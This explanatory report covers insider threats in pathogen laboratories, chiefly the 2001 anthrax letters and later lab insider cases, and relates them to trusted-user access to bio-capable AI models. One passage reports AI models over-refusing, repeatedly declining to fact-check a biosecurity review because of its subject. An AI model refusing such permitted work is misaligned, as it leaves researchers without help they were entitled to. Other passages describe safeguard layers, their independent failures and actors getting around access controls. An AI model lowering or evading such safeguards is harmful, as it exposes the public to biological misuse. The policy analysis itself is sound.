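# Laboratory insider incidents and the control of trusted users of bio-capable AI

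## Pathogen laboratories, bio-capable AI and the people trusted with them

Laboratory insider risk is the danger that someone with authorised access to a dangerous pathogen will steal, misuse or release it. Much of current US policy on this risk took shape after the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI concluded in 2008 were the work of a longtime employee of an Army research institute. Laboratories now check the backgrounds of people who work with the most dangerous agents, assess whether they are fit to keep their access, sometimes require a second person in the room, and watch for signs of misuse.

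AI companies have more recently begun to trust a group of people in a comparable way. Their strongest products are bio-capable AI, models that can give expert-level help with biological research, including work that someone could misuse. The companies offer these models to the public with heavy biological safeguards, and to some biologists they have vetted with fewer. A person or organisation approved for this access is a trusted user. The scheme for vetting, approving and supervising trusted users is a trusted access programme, which some sources call "managed access".

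### Containment, control lists and two kinds of safety

Microbiology laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, each with its own requirements for building design, equipment and working practice. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when someone breathes them in, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Staff handle them inside ventilated cabinets, and air flows into the laboratory from the corridor to keep microbes from drifting out. Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola virus, which often kill and for which there have been few vaccines or treatments. Workers wear sealed suits with their own air supply, or reach into gas-tight cabinets through built-in gloves.

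A biosafety level describes the laboratory and the work done in it. A separate US system, the Federal Select Agent Program, vets the people who work with certain pathogens and toxins, called select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the programme, which regulates the possession, use and transfer of these agents. Anyone who wants access to one must pass a Security Risk Assessment, in which the FBI checks databases for a fixed set of disqualifying facts. The select agent list does not match the biosafety levels exactly. For example, the tuberculosis bacterium calls for level 3 but is not a select agent, while researchers handle some of the listed toxins at level 2.

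Since 2012, the agents in the highest risk group, including the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and the smallpox virus, have been classed as Tier 1 and subject to extra personnel rules. In 2009, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had recommended sorting the list by risk. *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability*, a chapter of the committee's report, gives much of the reasoning. Scientists feared that tighter personnel checks would drive good people out of the field, and sorting the list would limit the strictest measures to fewer agents.

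Biosafety is the management of accidents and errors, while biosecurity is the prevention of theft and deliberate misuse. The two share many tools, as the research institute GovAI points out in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*. Limiting who may enter a laboratory hinders thieves and keeps untrained people away from hazards. Near-miss reports are meant to prevent accidents, but they can also reveal work that breaks the rules.

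### What the strongest models can do in biology

The leading models of late 2026 outscore specialists by a wide margin on written tests. SecureBio, which tests models before release, ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions drawn from laboratory work. The model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6% (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra but did worse than that model on two other biology tests, so SecureBio saw no step change. The scores exclude questions the model refused and come from a version with some safeguards off, so they measure what the model knows, which is more than a member of the public can get out of it.

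Longer tasks give similar results. In one of SecureBio's tests, a model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers alone. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biological safeguards removed, scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks and in some cases beat the published baseline. Anthropic reported a harder comparison with people in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document on abilities and safeguards published with the model). The model received measurements on a set of RNA sequences, with no explanation of what they meant, and had to predict the values for new sequences and design better ones. Fifty-seven people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology had done the same task, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matched the best of them.

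Experts who work alongside the models are less impressed. Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet rated one of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. The reviewers found order-of-magnitude errors and figures that turned out to be guesses, and the model kept returning to the same design however they phrased the request. OpenAI had two leading pandemic scientists test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, using open-ended prompts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model struggles to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats.

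The newest results are mixed. In November 2026 Anthropic published exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2 in which each team had 16 hours to complete a research task. One task was about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 13 of its 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days unaided. Yet no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes these findings, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Anthropic's reading of them but doubts that the method would give advance notice of the model that finally overcomes these failures.

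None of this measures risk directly, because a benchmark score is evidence only about a model's answers, and risk depends on whether a person who wants to do harm gets further with a model than without one. Uplift trials come closer, because they compare participants who are given a model with participants who are not. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, summarises three such studies. A randomised trial of novices doing hands-on laboratory work found no statistically significant benefit. Another study found higher completion rates with a model but had too few participants to be conclusive, and a study of computer-based biology found a substantial benefit. The randomised trial's null result reflects the models of mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

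The null result is weaker still as evidence about trusted users. NTI attributes it to novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only at the bench. A vetted biologist already has that skill, and usually a working laboratory. Expertise also helps in using the model. Anthropic's testers noticed that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. However, a virologist has less need of a model for virology. The model would probably help them more just outside their own specialism, and the evidence for that kind of help is stronger. When Anthropic had teams plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, graders could not reliably tell the work of plant specialists from that of general microbiologists using the same model.

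### Why developers restrict biological help

Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1, though it concedes that it cannot be fully confident either way, and judges that the model falls short of CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same two judgements. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR noted that the open question is now whether models can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. In June 2026, Anthropic had already written that its CB-2 judgement for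 Mythos 5 was much less clear than before, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

OpenAI uses a comparable scale. It rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI has taken this precautionary approach since at least July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that it belonged there. So developers restrict biological help mainly because they cannot rule out the danger.

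Anthropic has some evidence of attempted misuse. In September 2026 it disclosed that it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Two involved gain-of-function research (enhancing a pathogen in order to study it) on dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not see the cases as signs of an imminent threat, but it concluded that state actors of concern run serious dual-use research and routinely get around its access controls.

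The restrictions have two layers. Developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The layers can fail independently. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biology classifiers off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. Earlier models had refused all of them, as did an updated version that OpenAI then supplied. Such failures matter for trusted access because, as SecureBio observed, a developer may switch classifiers off for trusted users, leaving only the model's own training.

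Both layers respond mostly to what a person types, and a vaccine researcher may type much the same thing as an attacker. Experts whom NTI interviewed suggested that safeguards often hinder benevolent use. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, gives an example in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). While writing a review of biosecurity benchmarks, he used AI agents to check his facts and citations, but nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject, so he did the checking by hand.

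Developers can loosen the rules for everyone, up to a point. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they were catching too many harmless questions, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The remaining restrictions exclude many of the people with the best reasons to ask, since anyone developing an antiviral drug does virology every day.

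Developers lift biology restrictions for particular users. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI released its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, through a trusted access programme in April 2026, with the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the first partners. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a newer version, lists trust-based access among the safeguards.

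### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person who commits a harmful act using access that an institution knowingly gave them. The institution knew who the person was and what they could access, but not necessarily what they intended.

Some malicious insiders intend to do harm when they apply, and others form the intention years later, out of grievance, conviction or need of money. Either kind can have a clean record when they are screened. The National Academies committee stressed that the people accused or convicted in several major US terrorism and espionage cases had already passed their screening.

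A careless insider doesn't intend harm, but might skip a step in a laboratory procedure or, as a biologist with access to a model, let a student borrow a login. GovAI has proposed that developers require biosafety certification before giving anyone access to high-risk models, which would do more to prevent carelessness than malice. A coerced insider acts under threat or blackmail. Judging people's character is a poor defence against coercion, because even honest people can be coerced by threats to their families.

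Two other kinds of people can leave much the same trail in an access log as insiders do. An outsider with stolen credentials uses access that the institution gave to somebody else. An impostor is granted their own access after lying about who they are or where they work. Impostors and malicious insiders are easy to confuse because both deceive. A virologist who truthfully states their identity and institute but hides a bad purpose is an insider, while someone who applies in that virologist's name is an impostor, whom a good identity check ought to stop.

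The definition of an insider is harder to apply when the trusted user is an organisation. The developer approves a company or institute, which then gives its staff access. An employee who misuses that access is still an insider, because the employer granted it knowingly, even if the developer does not know who the employee is.

After its five cases, Anthropic concluded that safe access would need "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy" and enough retained data to spot misuse. These signals are effective against thieves and impostors, but much less so against someone whose account, employer and credentials are all genuine.

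Screening of DNA orders has had the same weakness. Edward You, who joined FBI headquarters in 2008 to work on biosecurity policy, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the people who drafted the US guidance had to ask what customers were ordering and with what intent. They built lists and screens for the first question and did much less about the second. A classifier on a public model also mainly assesses what someone asks for. When a developer relaxes it for a trusted user, safety depends more on that user's intent, which pathogen laboratories have tried to judge and control since 2001. Which of their controls would work on people with legitimate access to a model?

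## The anthrax letters and the warnings that were missed

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations in New York and Florida and to two US senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people fell ill. Eleven had inhaled the spores, and five of them died: a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. The other eleven were infected through the skin and survived.

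The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) uses the postmarks to trace the mailings. The first letters, to NBC and the New York Post, went through the Trenton sorting centre in New Jersey on 18 September. The letters to the senators followed on 9 October, four days after the first victim had died. The notes carried the date of the 11 September attacks and phrases such as "DEATH TO AMERICA". The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and about 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. One Washington sorting centre stayed shut for more than two years, and the Trenton centre for more than three.

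### Seven years of investigation

Agents from the FBI and the Postal Inspection Service looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects and interviewed over 10,000 witnesses on six continents. In the early years, they could not tell whether a government, a terrorist group or one person had sent the letters. For a time they suspected Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher whom they later cleared.

Genetics eventually narrowed the search. All five of the dead had the same strain of the bacterium, called Ames, but laboratories around the world held it, so investigators could not trace the letters from the strain alone. Scientists then grew bacteria from the letters on plates and noticed that some colonies looked different from the rest. These colonies carried distinctive mutations. The investigators developed tests for four of the mutations and applied them to Ames samples collected from laboratories.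 By 2007 they had concluded that the spores in the letters descended from a single flask, labelled RMR-1029, at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the institute since 1980 and helped develop anthrax vaccines, had created and looked after the flask. The investigators examined everyone else with access to it and ruled them out. They cited as evidence against Ivins his unusual night hours in the laboratory before each mailing, his fears that his vaccine work was about to fail, and his habit of posting packages from distant towns under false names. The letters were mailed from a Princeton mailbox outside an office of Kappa Kappa Gamma, a sorority he had been obsessed with since a member turned him down for a date in the 1960s.

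The investigators acknowledged that all of this evidence was circumstantial. Even so, the US attorney in Washington said in 2008 that prosecutors could prove Ivins's guilt to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt (Associated Press, 2011). Prosecutors were still seeking permission to ask for an indictment in the summer of 2008 when Ivins, who knew they were preparing to charge him, took an overdose. He died on 29 July, before he could be charged. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had mailed the letters alone. His lawyer had insisted from the start that he was innocent and said that a trial would have shown it (The Washington Times, 2008).

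### Doubts about the case

The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the science behind the investigation. Its committee reported in February 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. The genetic results were consistent with descent from Ivins's flask but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility. The FBI's instructions to laboratories were also too loose to ensure that they all prepared comparison samples the same way.

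The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating the sender's skill or how long the work had taken, which it said could have been anywhere from two or three days to several months. The Justice Department had written that the sender must have had significant technical skill, a claim that shortened the list of suspects. Some of the FBI's scientific advisers had wanted more testing of the genetic method. One of them, Keim, told ProPublica that he learned only after Ivins's death that the bureau had turned the request down.

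The review did not examine the detective work or offer a view on whether Ivins was responsible. Critics have sometimes read more into it. emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a blog post by Marcy Wheeler, cites an argument that the review gives strong reasons why Ivins probably could not have made the powder in his laboratory. The review's range for how long the powder took to make begins at two or three days, which hardly supports that argument. Wheeler's point about the mailbox is stronger. It was almost three and a half hours' drive from Ivins's home, and the sorority had chapters much nearer. Prosecutors answered that he had a history of long night drives to post things.

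The other main doubt concerns who could have reached the spores. *Secret Reports* (Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) draws on two confidential reviews of security at Fort Detrick from 2002, one by Sandia National Laboratories and the other by Army auditors. The reviewers reported that new employees handled dangerous germs before their background checks were complete. A researcher, an aide or a temporary worker could have walked out with a few drops of anthrax. The Sandia team found that the personnel database omitted 213 of the institute's employees and still listed 80 who had left. A tube of Ivins's spores had sat for weeks in a refrigerator in another building.

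According to the Research Council, the powder in the letters did not come directly from the flask, so if the flask was the source, somebody had grown new spores from a sample of it. A few drops would have been enough, and a thief could have taken them without visibly depleting the original. Ivins had also shared his spores with colleagues and outside laboratories, and the FBI said it had to rule out as many as 419 people. The Justice Department replied that agents had checked everyone with card access to the high-containment rooms and then investigated everyone who could in theory have reached the spores. The card records make the chaotic staff lists less worrying, but they are less help in tracing material that had already left those rooms.

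Ivins remains the best-supported suspect, but no court has tested the evidence against him. In 2012, federal guidance for laboratories described a scientist as the "most likely perpetrator". Culp (2013) objects in *Lessons not learned* that this wording softens the Justice Department's unequivocal conclusion, but the guidance's wording is probably more accurate.

### The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel

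A second inquiry, by the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, examined Ivins's mental health and what the Army could have known about it. The panel was also meant to draw lessons for preventing another attack. Royce Lamberth, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, authorised it in July 2009 in a secret order, at the Justice Department's request. Gregory Saathoff, a forensic psychiatrist at the University of Virginia and a longtime FBI consultant, had proposed the panel and became its chairman. He recruited five more psychiatrists, a physician specialising in toxicology and two officials of the American Red Cross, where Ivins had volunteered.

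Because Ivins was dead, the panel's nine members worked from records. They had the FBI's case file, including notes from hundreds of interviews, along with his professional and personal e-mails and documents from the Army institute and the Red Cross. They also had his sealed psychiatric records, which went back to 1978 and which the Justice Department had obtained by court order after his death. Saathoff (2023) said in *Insider Threat Behaviors in the Anthrax Mailings of 2001* that the psychiatric records had convinced him a panel was needed. The panel filed its report in August 2010, and the court released a redacted version in March 2011. In 2023, Saathoff still hoped the judge would unseal the rest.

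The panel's main finding was that the attacks "could have been anticipated—and prevented" (quoted in CIDRAP, *NEWS SCAN*, 2011). Ivins had a long history of diagnosable mental illness when the institute hired him in 1980. The panel reasoned that he would not have received a secret-level clearance if the Army had known about it, and that he could not have worked with anthrax without that clearance. *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* (Ryan, 2011) quotes another key finding, that the disqualifying information was "accessible to personnel had it been pursued".

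The panel endorsed the Justice Department's conclusion. It believed Ivins wanted to take revenge on a range of imagined enemies, feel more important, and rescue his vaccine research. At least one member has since sounded less certain. Schouten (2019), in *NC3 Insider Threats*, writes that Ivins "is believed to have" sent the letters and that his specific motives "have never been determined". According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists.

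The panel's central recommendation, out of 14, was to require anyone seeking or holding a clearance to consent to the release of their medical records. This proposal adds to a wider dispute over employers' use of psychiatric files. According to Culp, the members wanted organisations to keep their access to the records as broad as possible, to use it even when a person has no particular symptom or diagnosis, and to deny pathogen access to any scientist who declines to renew the consent. The panel also wanted the military to train background investigators to recognise signs of mental illness and follow them up thoroughly.

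### Where each warning stopped

The panel's account describes several separate failures. Most of the warnings had already reached someone in government, or were within the Army's reach.

The earliest documented warning came in 1987, when Ivins put question marks beside some of the questions on his clearance forms instead of answering them. According to Gustavson's summary in *NTI Seminar* of a later talk by Schouten, the questions were about depression and multiple personality disorder, and nobody ever asked Ivins what the marks meant. The people reviewing his clearance already had this information, but they accepted a form on which he had neither admitted nor denied a relevant illness.

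Ivins's annual medical forms also contained warnings. He left out his psychiatric history but disclosed some of his treatment, and the Army did not pursue the questions these partial answers raised. A system that relies on people to report their own illnesses will miss whatever they hide, and in this case the reviewers also missed part of what Ivins had disclosed.

His therapists sent officials letters that should have caused alarm, according to Gustavson, but no one read them because of their "length and illegibility". Officials could have worked through the bad handwriting or phoned the therapists to ask what the letters said.

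Background investigators could also have telephoned a psychiatrist who had treated Ivins about a year before the institute hired him, since he gave her name on his disclosure forms. CBS News' *Panel*, published the day the findings came out, says that they neither interviewed her nor looked at her records. In 1980 those investigators worked for the US Office of Personnel Management, a civilian agency, so the people who checked his past would not be supervising him. When the letters arrived in 2001, the psychiatrist immediately wondered whether Ivins was behind them, although she had not seen him for two decades, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011).

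The Army's failure to use Ivins's consents is the hardest to excuse. He repeatedly signed waivers that allowed it to obtain his medical and psychiatric records, but it never requested them from his clinicians or interviewed any of the psychologists or counsellors who had treated him. The panel blamed investigators for failing to follow up the clues they had. The institute declined to comment, citing medical privacy and pending lawsuits, so the public has no account from the Army of why nobody used the waivers. They may have been routine paperwork that no official had a specific duty to act on.

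The consents mattered because some of the most serious information was in those files and almost nowhere else. Over the two decades before the letters, Ivins had committed repeated break-ins and burglaries, some of them at sorority houses. Nobody caught him, so a search of police records would have found nothing. Culp reports that he disclosed the crimes only to his psychiatrists. Clinicians do not normally pass such information to an employer, so the Army's practical way to learn of the burglaries was to use the waivers it had already collected.

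The same files would have led to a more urgent warning. In 2000, the year before the letters, a therapist stopped treating Ivins because she feared he might kill someone, according to Saathoff. In the months before the mailings, he also wrote to a friend that he had "incredible paranoid, delusional thoughts at times" and feared losing control of his behaviour, according to government documents cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Delving into the suspect’s state of mind*. Neither the therapist nor the friend decided who could work with anthrax.

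The panel also criticised Ivins's colleagues, who watched him deteriorate and said nothing, even when he had a black eye from a drunken fall. Schouten calls such reluctance to report co-workers a major obstacle to spotting insiders. But the panel's example comes from Ivins's final months at the institute, after the FBI had searched his house. Reporting him then might have protected his colleagues or Ivins himself, though it could not have prevented the letters of 2001.

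In mid-October 2001, after both sets of letters had been sent but before the outbreak ended, Ivins sought treatment for a hand infection that Saathoff says was anthrax. Staff at the institute had to report any medical problem, but Ivins went to an outside doctor and told nobody at work. If the diagnosis is right, the infection would be important evidence of guilt. As a warning, however, it depended on Ivins reporting himself, as the annual forms did.

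Ivins kept his laboratory access for years after the attacks. The military gave him a security clearance in September 2004, the year investigators began to suspect him, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. The New York Sun's *Despite Demons, Ivins Stayed At High-Security Lab* attributes his continued access to privacy concerns, bureaucratic loopholes and the demands of the criminal investigation. The Army withdrew his access to the Ames strain in November 2007, after the search of his house, and barred him from all its laboratories four months later, when he failed to report an accident promptly. The FBI did not question his therapists until July 2008, when he was in hospital against his will.

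### Who sat on the panel, and what they already knew

Critics attacked the panel as soon as its findings appeared. *Psychologizing Bruce Ivins* (2011), a blog post, lists the members' connections. Saathoff had advised the FBI's crisis-response staff since 1996. He was also president of the Research Strategies Network, the national-security organisation that published the report. The panel's vice-chairman, one of its two Red Cross officials, sat on the network's board. Other members had worked for the military or advised the Department of Homeland Security. The Red Cross officials had backgrounds in telecommunications and banking, and the report included a nine-page appendix on their own organisation's dealings with Ivins.

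Saathoff answered some of this at the time, saying that the members were unpaid and that, although the FBI paid $38,000 in expenses, no government agency reviewed or changed the report before it was finished. His answer addresses direct interference, but not the fact that he chose the members and had already been a consultant on the investigation.

Wheeler complained that the Justice Department had refused to allow an independent review of the case against Ivins. Leahy, one of the intended victims, had called the case inadequate in August 2008, and Representatives Rush Holt and Jerry Nadler later pressed for a review. The department declined, arguing in part that reviewing the detective work could harm continuing litigation. In March 2010 the White House threatened to veto a bill that would have required a review. Meanwhile, a psychiatric study of Ivins, who had died, went ahead in secret.

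These ties weaken the panel's opinion on guilt far more than its findings about paperwork. The judge had asked the panel to examine Ivins's mental health and draw lessons, and its members had no special expertise in the spore evidence. They accepted that the powder came from Ivins's flask and finished their report six months before the Research Council questioned how firmly anyone could say so. Reynolds (2011), in *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*, quotes their observation that Ivins acknowledged being the flask's "sole custodian", but that does not mean only he could get at its contents. The unread letters and unused waivers, by contrast, are documented, and they embarrassed the Army. Anyone with the full files could check them, but outsiders cannot, because the files are sealed.

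Hindsight is a more serious problem. The members already knew whom the FBI had accused when they read thirty years of records, and a question mark on a 1987 form looks sinister to a reader who expects to find a murderer. Judging its value as a warning would require knowing how many other employees left odd answers, or saw a psychiatrist, and never harmed anybody. *Psychologizing Bruce Ivins* makes the related point that psychiatrists are poor at predicting who will be dangerous and wrongly flag many harmless people. The panel's executive summary does not mention this limitation.

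The burglaries are less open to this objection. An employer can deny a man access to anthrax because he breaks into houses, without having to predict that he will become violent. The therapist's fear in 2000 is also better evidence than the question marks, because it predates the letters. There is therefore good evidence that the Army could have found grounds to remove Ivins before 2001. It is less certain that removing him would have prevented the attacks, because that is true only if he was guilty.

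### If Ivins was innocent

If someone other than Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the faults in the system would be just as real. The Army would still have given him access to anthrax for more than twenty years without reading the records he had agreed to release, and the letters from his therapists would still have gone unread. But the case would no longer be evidence that fixing those faults stops attacks. A stricter suitability assessment, which judges whether someone is trustworthy and stable enough to keep their access, would have removed Ivins and left the real sender in place.

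Other organisations have made the same mistakes in cases where nobody disputes who was responsible. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes the case of Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who shot dead thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors for years. The Army kept detailed files on its officers only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved on, and the evaluations it passed on to Hasan's new posts were all positive. As with Ivins, people close to him had seen the danger, but the Army's procedures kept that information from those who could have removed him.

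The loose security of 2002 would matter even more if Ivins was innocent. The sender might have been another insider with a cleaner medical file, or an outsider who had obtained the strain from one of the many laboratories that held it. Reading psychiatric records would have done little to stop either. Better stock control might have helped somewhat, but the Sandia team warned that even perfect records would offer little chance of detecting a theft, because a worker could take a trace of the material and grow more. In 2003 the Army adopted a broader "biosurety" programme, with closer tracking of its germ stocks. People with access to the high-containment rooms now also undergo regular medical, mental health and behavioural screening, including checks on prescription drug use.

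## Other laboratory insiders and what they did

Only a handful of laboratory workers are publicly known to have infected people on purpose. Carus (1998) looked for such cases while cataloguing biological crimes in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, which he later extended to the end of 2000. He examined 269 allegations that somebody had used, acquired, threatened to use or taken an interest in a biological agent. Excluding 20 that concerned governments, he could confirm 180. Of these, 137 were only threats or hoaxes, and the perpetrators obtained an agent in 33.

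Four of the 33 cases involved theft from a research or medical laboratory, and almost all the thieves had legitimate access to the place they stole from. Carus names three of them: Mitsuru Suzuki, a Japanese doctor; Diane Thompson, a hospital technician in Dallas; and Eric Kranz, a graduate student in Canada. The best-known cases since 2000 are more varied and include lost samples, hidden ties to a foreign government and alleged sabotage of a colleague's protective gear.

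### Suzuki and the missing motive

Suzuki was a physician and bacteriologist at Chiba University Hospital, near Tokyo, and also worked part time at a steel company's clinic. He told police he had stolen typhoid cultures from Japan's National Institute of Health, where he trained in September 1965. He had grown other cultures from patients' samples but reportedly preferred the stolen ones. Between 1964 and 1966, some of his colleagues, patients and relatives fell ill with typhoid or dysentery, some after eating food he had given them and others after he had treated them.

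Police estimated that 200 people were infected, four of whom died. Carus added up the separate incidents and counted at most 120 infections, also with four deaths. Prosecutors charged Suzuki over 13 incidents with 66 victims, and did not charge him with any deaths.

The trial court acquitted Suzuki on all 13 counts, but the appeal court convicted him on all of them. The Supreme Court of Japan upheld the convictions in May 1982, sixteen years after his arrest. Its published decision omits the defendant's name, but the incidents match those in Carus's account. The Supreme Court rejected the trial judges' doubts about the case. They had thought that some victims fell ill too soon for Suzuki to be the cause and that others might have caught typhoid naturally, and they had distrusted his confession.

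The best evidence against Suzuki came from bacteria recovered from the victims, which experts had tested in nine of the eleven typhoid incidents. All nine sets belonged to one subtype, the most common in Japan but responsible for only about a fifth of cases. They also had the same pattern of drug sensitivity as cultures that Suzuki kept. The court gave weight to details in his confession too. He had said that he contaminated a plate of clams at two or three o'clock one afternoon. Doctors who ate from the plate until about 1:30 stayed well, while a colleague who finished the leftovers at about 2:20 fell ill. The confession was less consistent about his methods, which makes it weaker evidence than the bacteria.

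His motive is much harder to establish. He first told police that he had been testing a theory, and later that he wanted revenge on a seniority system that left him unpaid. He believed the hospital discriminated against him because he had graduated elsewhere, and he complained that his relatives would not fund his research. Prosecutors argued that he was creating typhoid cases for his dissertation. Carus leans towards revenge, but the Supreme Court found no rational motive. It accepted that Suzuki had an abnormal personality and had acted on passing impulses to manipulate bacteria. Calling this a case of grievance therefore means relying on what he told the police, and a grievance against senior doctors hardly explains why he infected patients.

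The hospital could probably have stopped Suzuki much earlier. According to Carus, investigators learned that the hospital had discovered what Suzuki was doing more than a year before his arrest in April 1966, and had kept quiet to spare the university embarrassment. Most of the outbreaks in Carus's account began in August 1965 or later, so they would have come after the hospital knew. An official inquiry began only after someone sent the health ministry an anonymous tip.

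### Quarrels at work and at home

Diane Thompson, then 25, worked in the laboratory of St. Paul Medical Center in Dallas. In late October 1996, someone used a supervisor's computer while the supervisor was out to e-mail the staff, inviting them to help themselves to pastries in their lunchroom. Twelve laboratory workers fell ill, as did someone who shared a muffin that one of them had taken home. Four were hospitalized and five others went to emergency rooms, but nobody died.

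Eight of the victims tested positive for a rare strain of *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. A leftover muffin and a vial in the laboratory's own stock contained the same strain, and some of the vial's contents appeared to be missing. The lunchroom had a combination lock, so an outsider was unlikely to be responsible. Thompson had ready access to the stock, but published accounts do not explain why the hospital's police first focused on her.

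They then found an earlier victim, Thompson's former boyfriend John Richey, who had been hospitalized with similar symptoms in 1995 after trying to end their relationship. Investigators concluded that she had swapped his sample for a healthy person's in the hospital's microbiology laboratory so that his doctors would not learn what was wrong. Richey suspected her at the time and eventually moved to another city. He said that she later admitted making him ill, and two of her co-workers supported his account. A court convicted her of five assaults and of falsifying documents, and sentenced her to twenty years. Her motive for harming Richey seems clear enough, but Carus gives none for the attack on her colleagues.

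Eric Kranz studied parasites at Macdonald College, near Montreal. In 1970 his housemates asked him to leave because he was not paying his share of the rent. Four of them later became seriously ill, two with acute respiratory failure, and a professor at the college identified a pig parasite that rarely affects people. Carus counts the case as confirmed and traces the parasite's eggs to his university's collection. Police charged Kranz with attempted murder, and he surrendered and appeared in court, but Carus reports no verdict.

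Some hospital staff used patients' blood. In 1998 a jury convicted Brian Stewart, whose job was drawing blood at a St. Louis hospital, of injecting his baby son with HIV six years earlier. The judge sentenced him to life in prison. Prosecutors believed that he had taken the blood from a patient at work and wanted to avoid paying child support. The same year, a Louisiana jury convicted Richard Schmidt, a doctor, of trying to murder a former lover in a similar way, after laboratory tests linked her infection to one of his patients. Carus counts infected blood as a natural source, separately from laboratory theft, so his figure of four thefts understates how often people exploited their access at work.

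The most recent case of this kind is only an allegation. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health stopped research at its Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, which studied Ebola and other deadly viruses, and put the director on leave. The health department blamed personnel issues among contract staff that had compromised the facility's safety culture. Fox News, citing an unnamed source, reported that one researcher had made a hole in another's protective equipment during a lovers' quarrel. If the report is right, the attacker did not need to obtain a pathogen, because the victim's own work already involved exposure risks. No court has examined the claim, and the department's public explanation was too vague to confirm it.

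### Lost vials and undeclared ties

Thomas Butler, a physician at Texas Tech University, had studied plague for decades. In January 2003 he told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Dozens of federal agents came to Lubbock, and Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials. He later withdrew the statement and said the agents had misled him into signing. What happened to the vials has never been publicly established.

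Prosecutors brought 69 charges against Butler. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of smuggling plague samples into the country and of lying to the FBI about the vials, but convicted him on 47 counts. Three of these concerned a parcel of plague samples that he sent to Tanzania without the required licence and under a misleading label. The other 44 were about money, mainly payments from drug companies that should have gone through the university. He received two years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

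Nobody showed that Butler meant to hurt anyone. He broke rules on shipping a dangerous organism, so in his handling of plague he was at most a careless insider. His financial crimes had no bearing on whether the plague was safe with him. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned that the prosecution might drive other scientists out of the field. Scientists might also have learned from it to keep quiet about missing samples, since Butler's troubles began when he reported his own.

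Xiangguo Qiu and her husband, Keding Cheng, worked at Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, where Qiu had helped develop a treatment for Ebola. Officials escorted them out in July 2019 and dismissed them in January 2021. For years the government resisted giving Parliament a full account, then released several hundred pages of files in February 2024.

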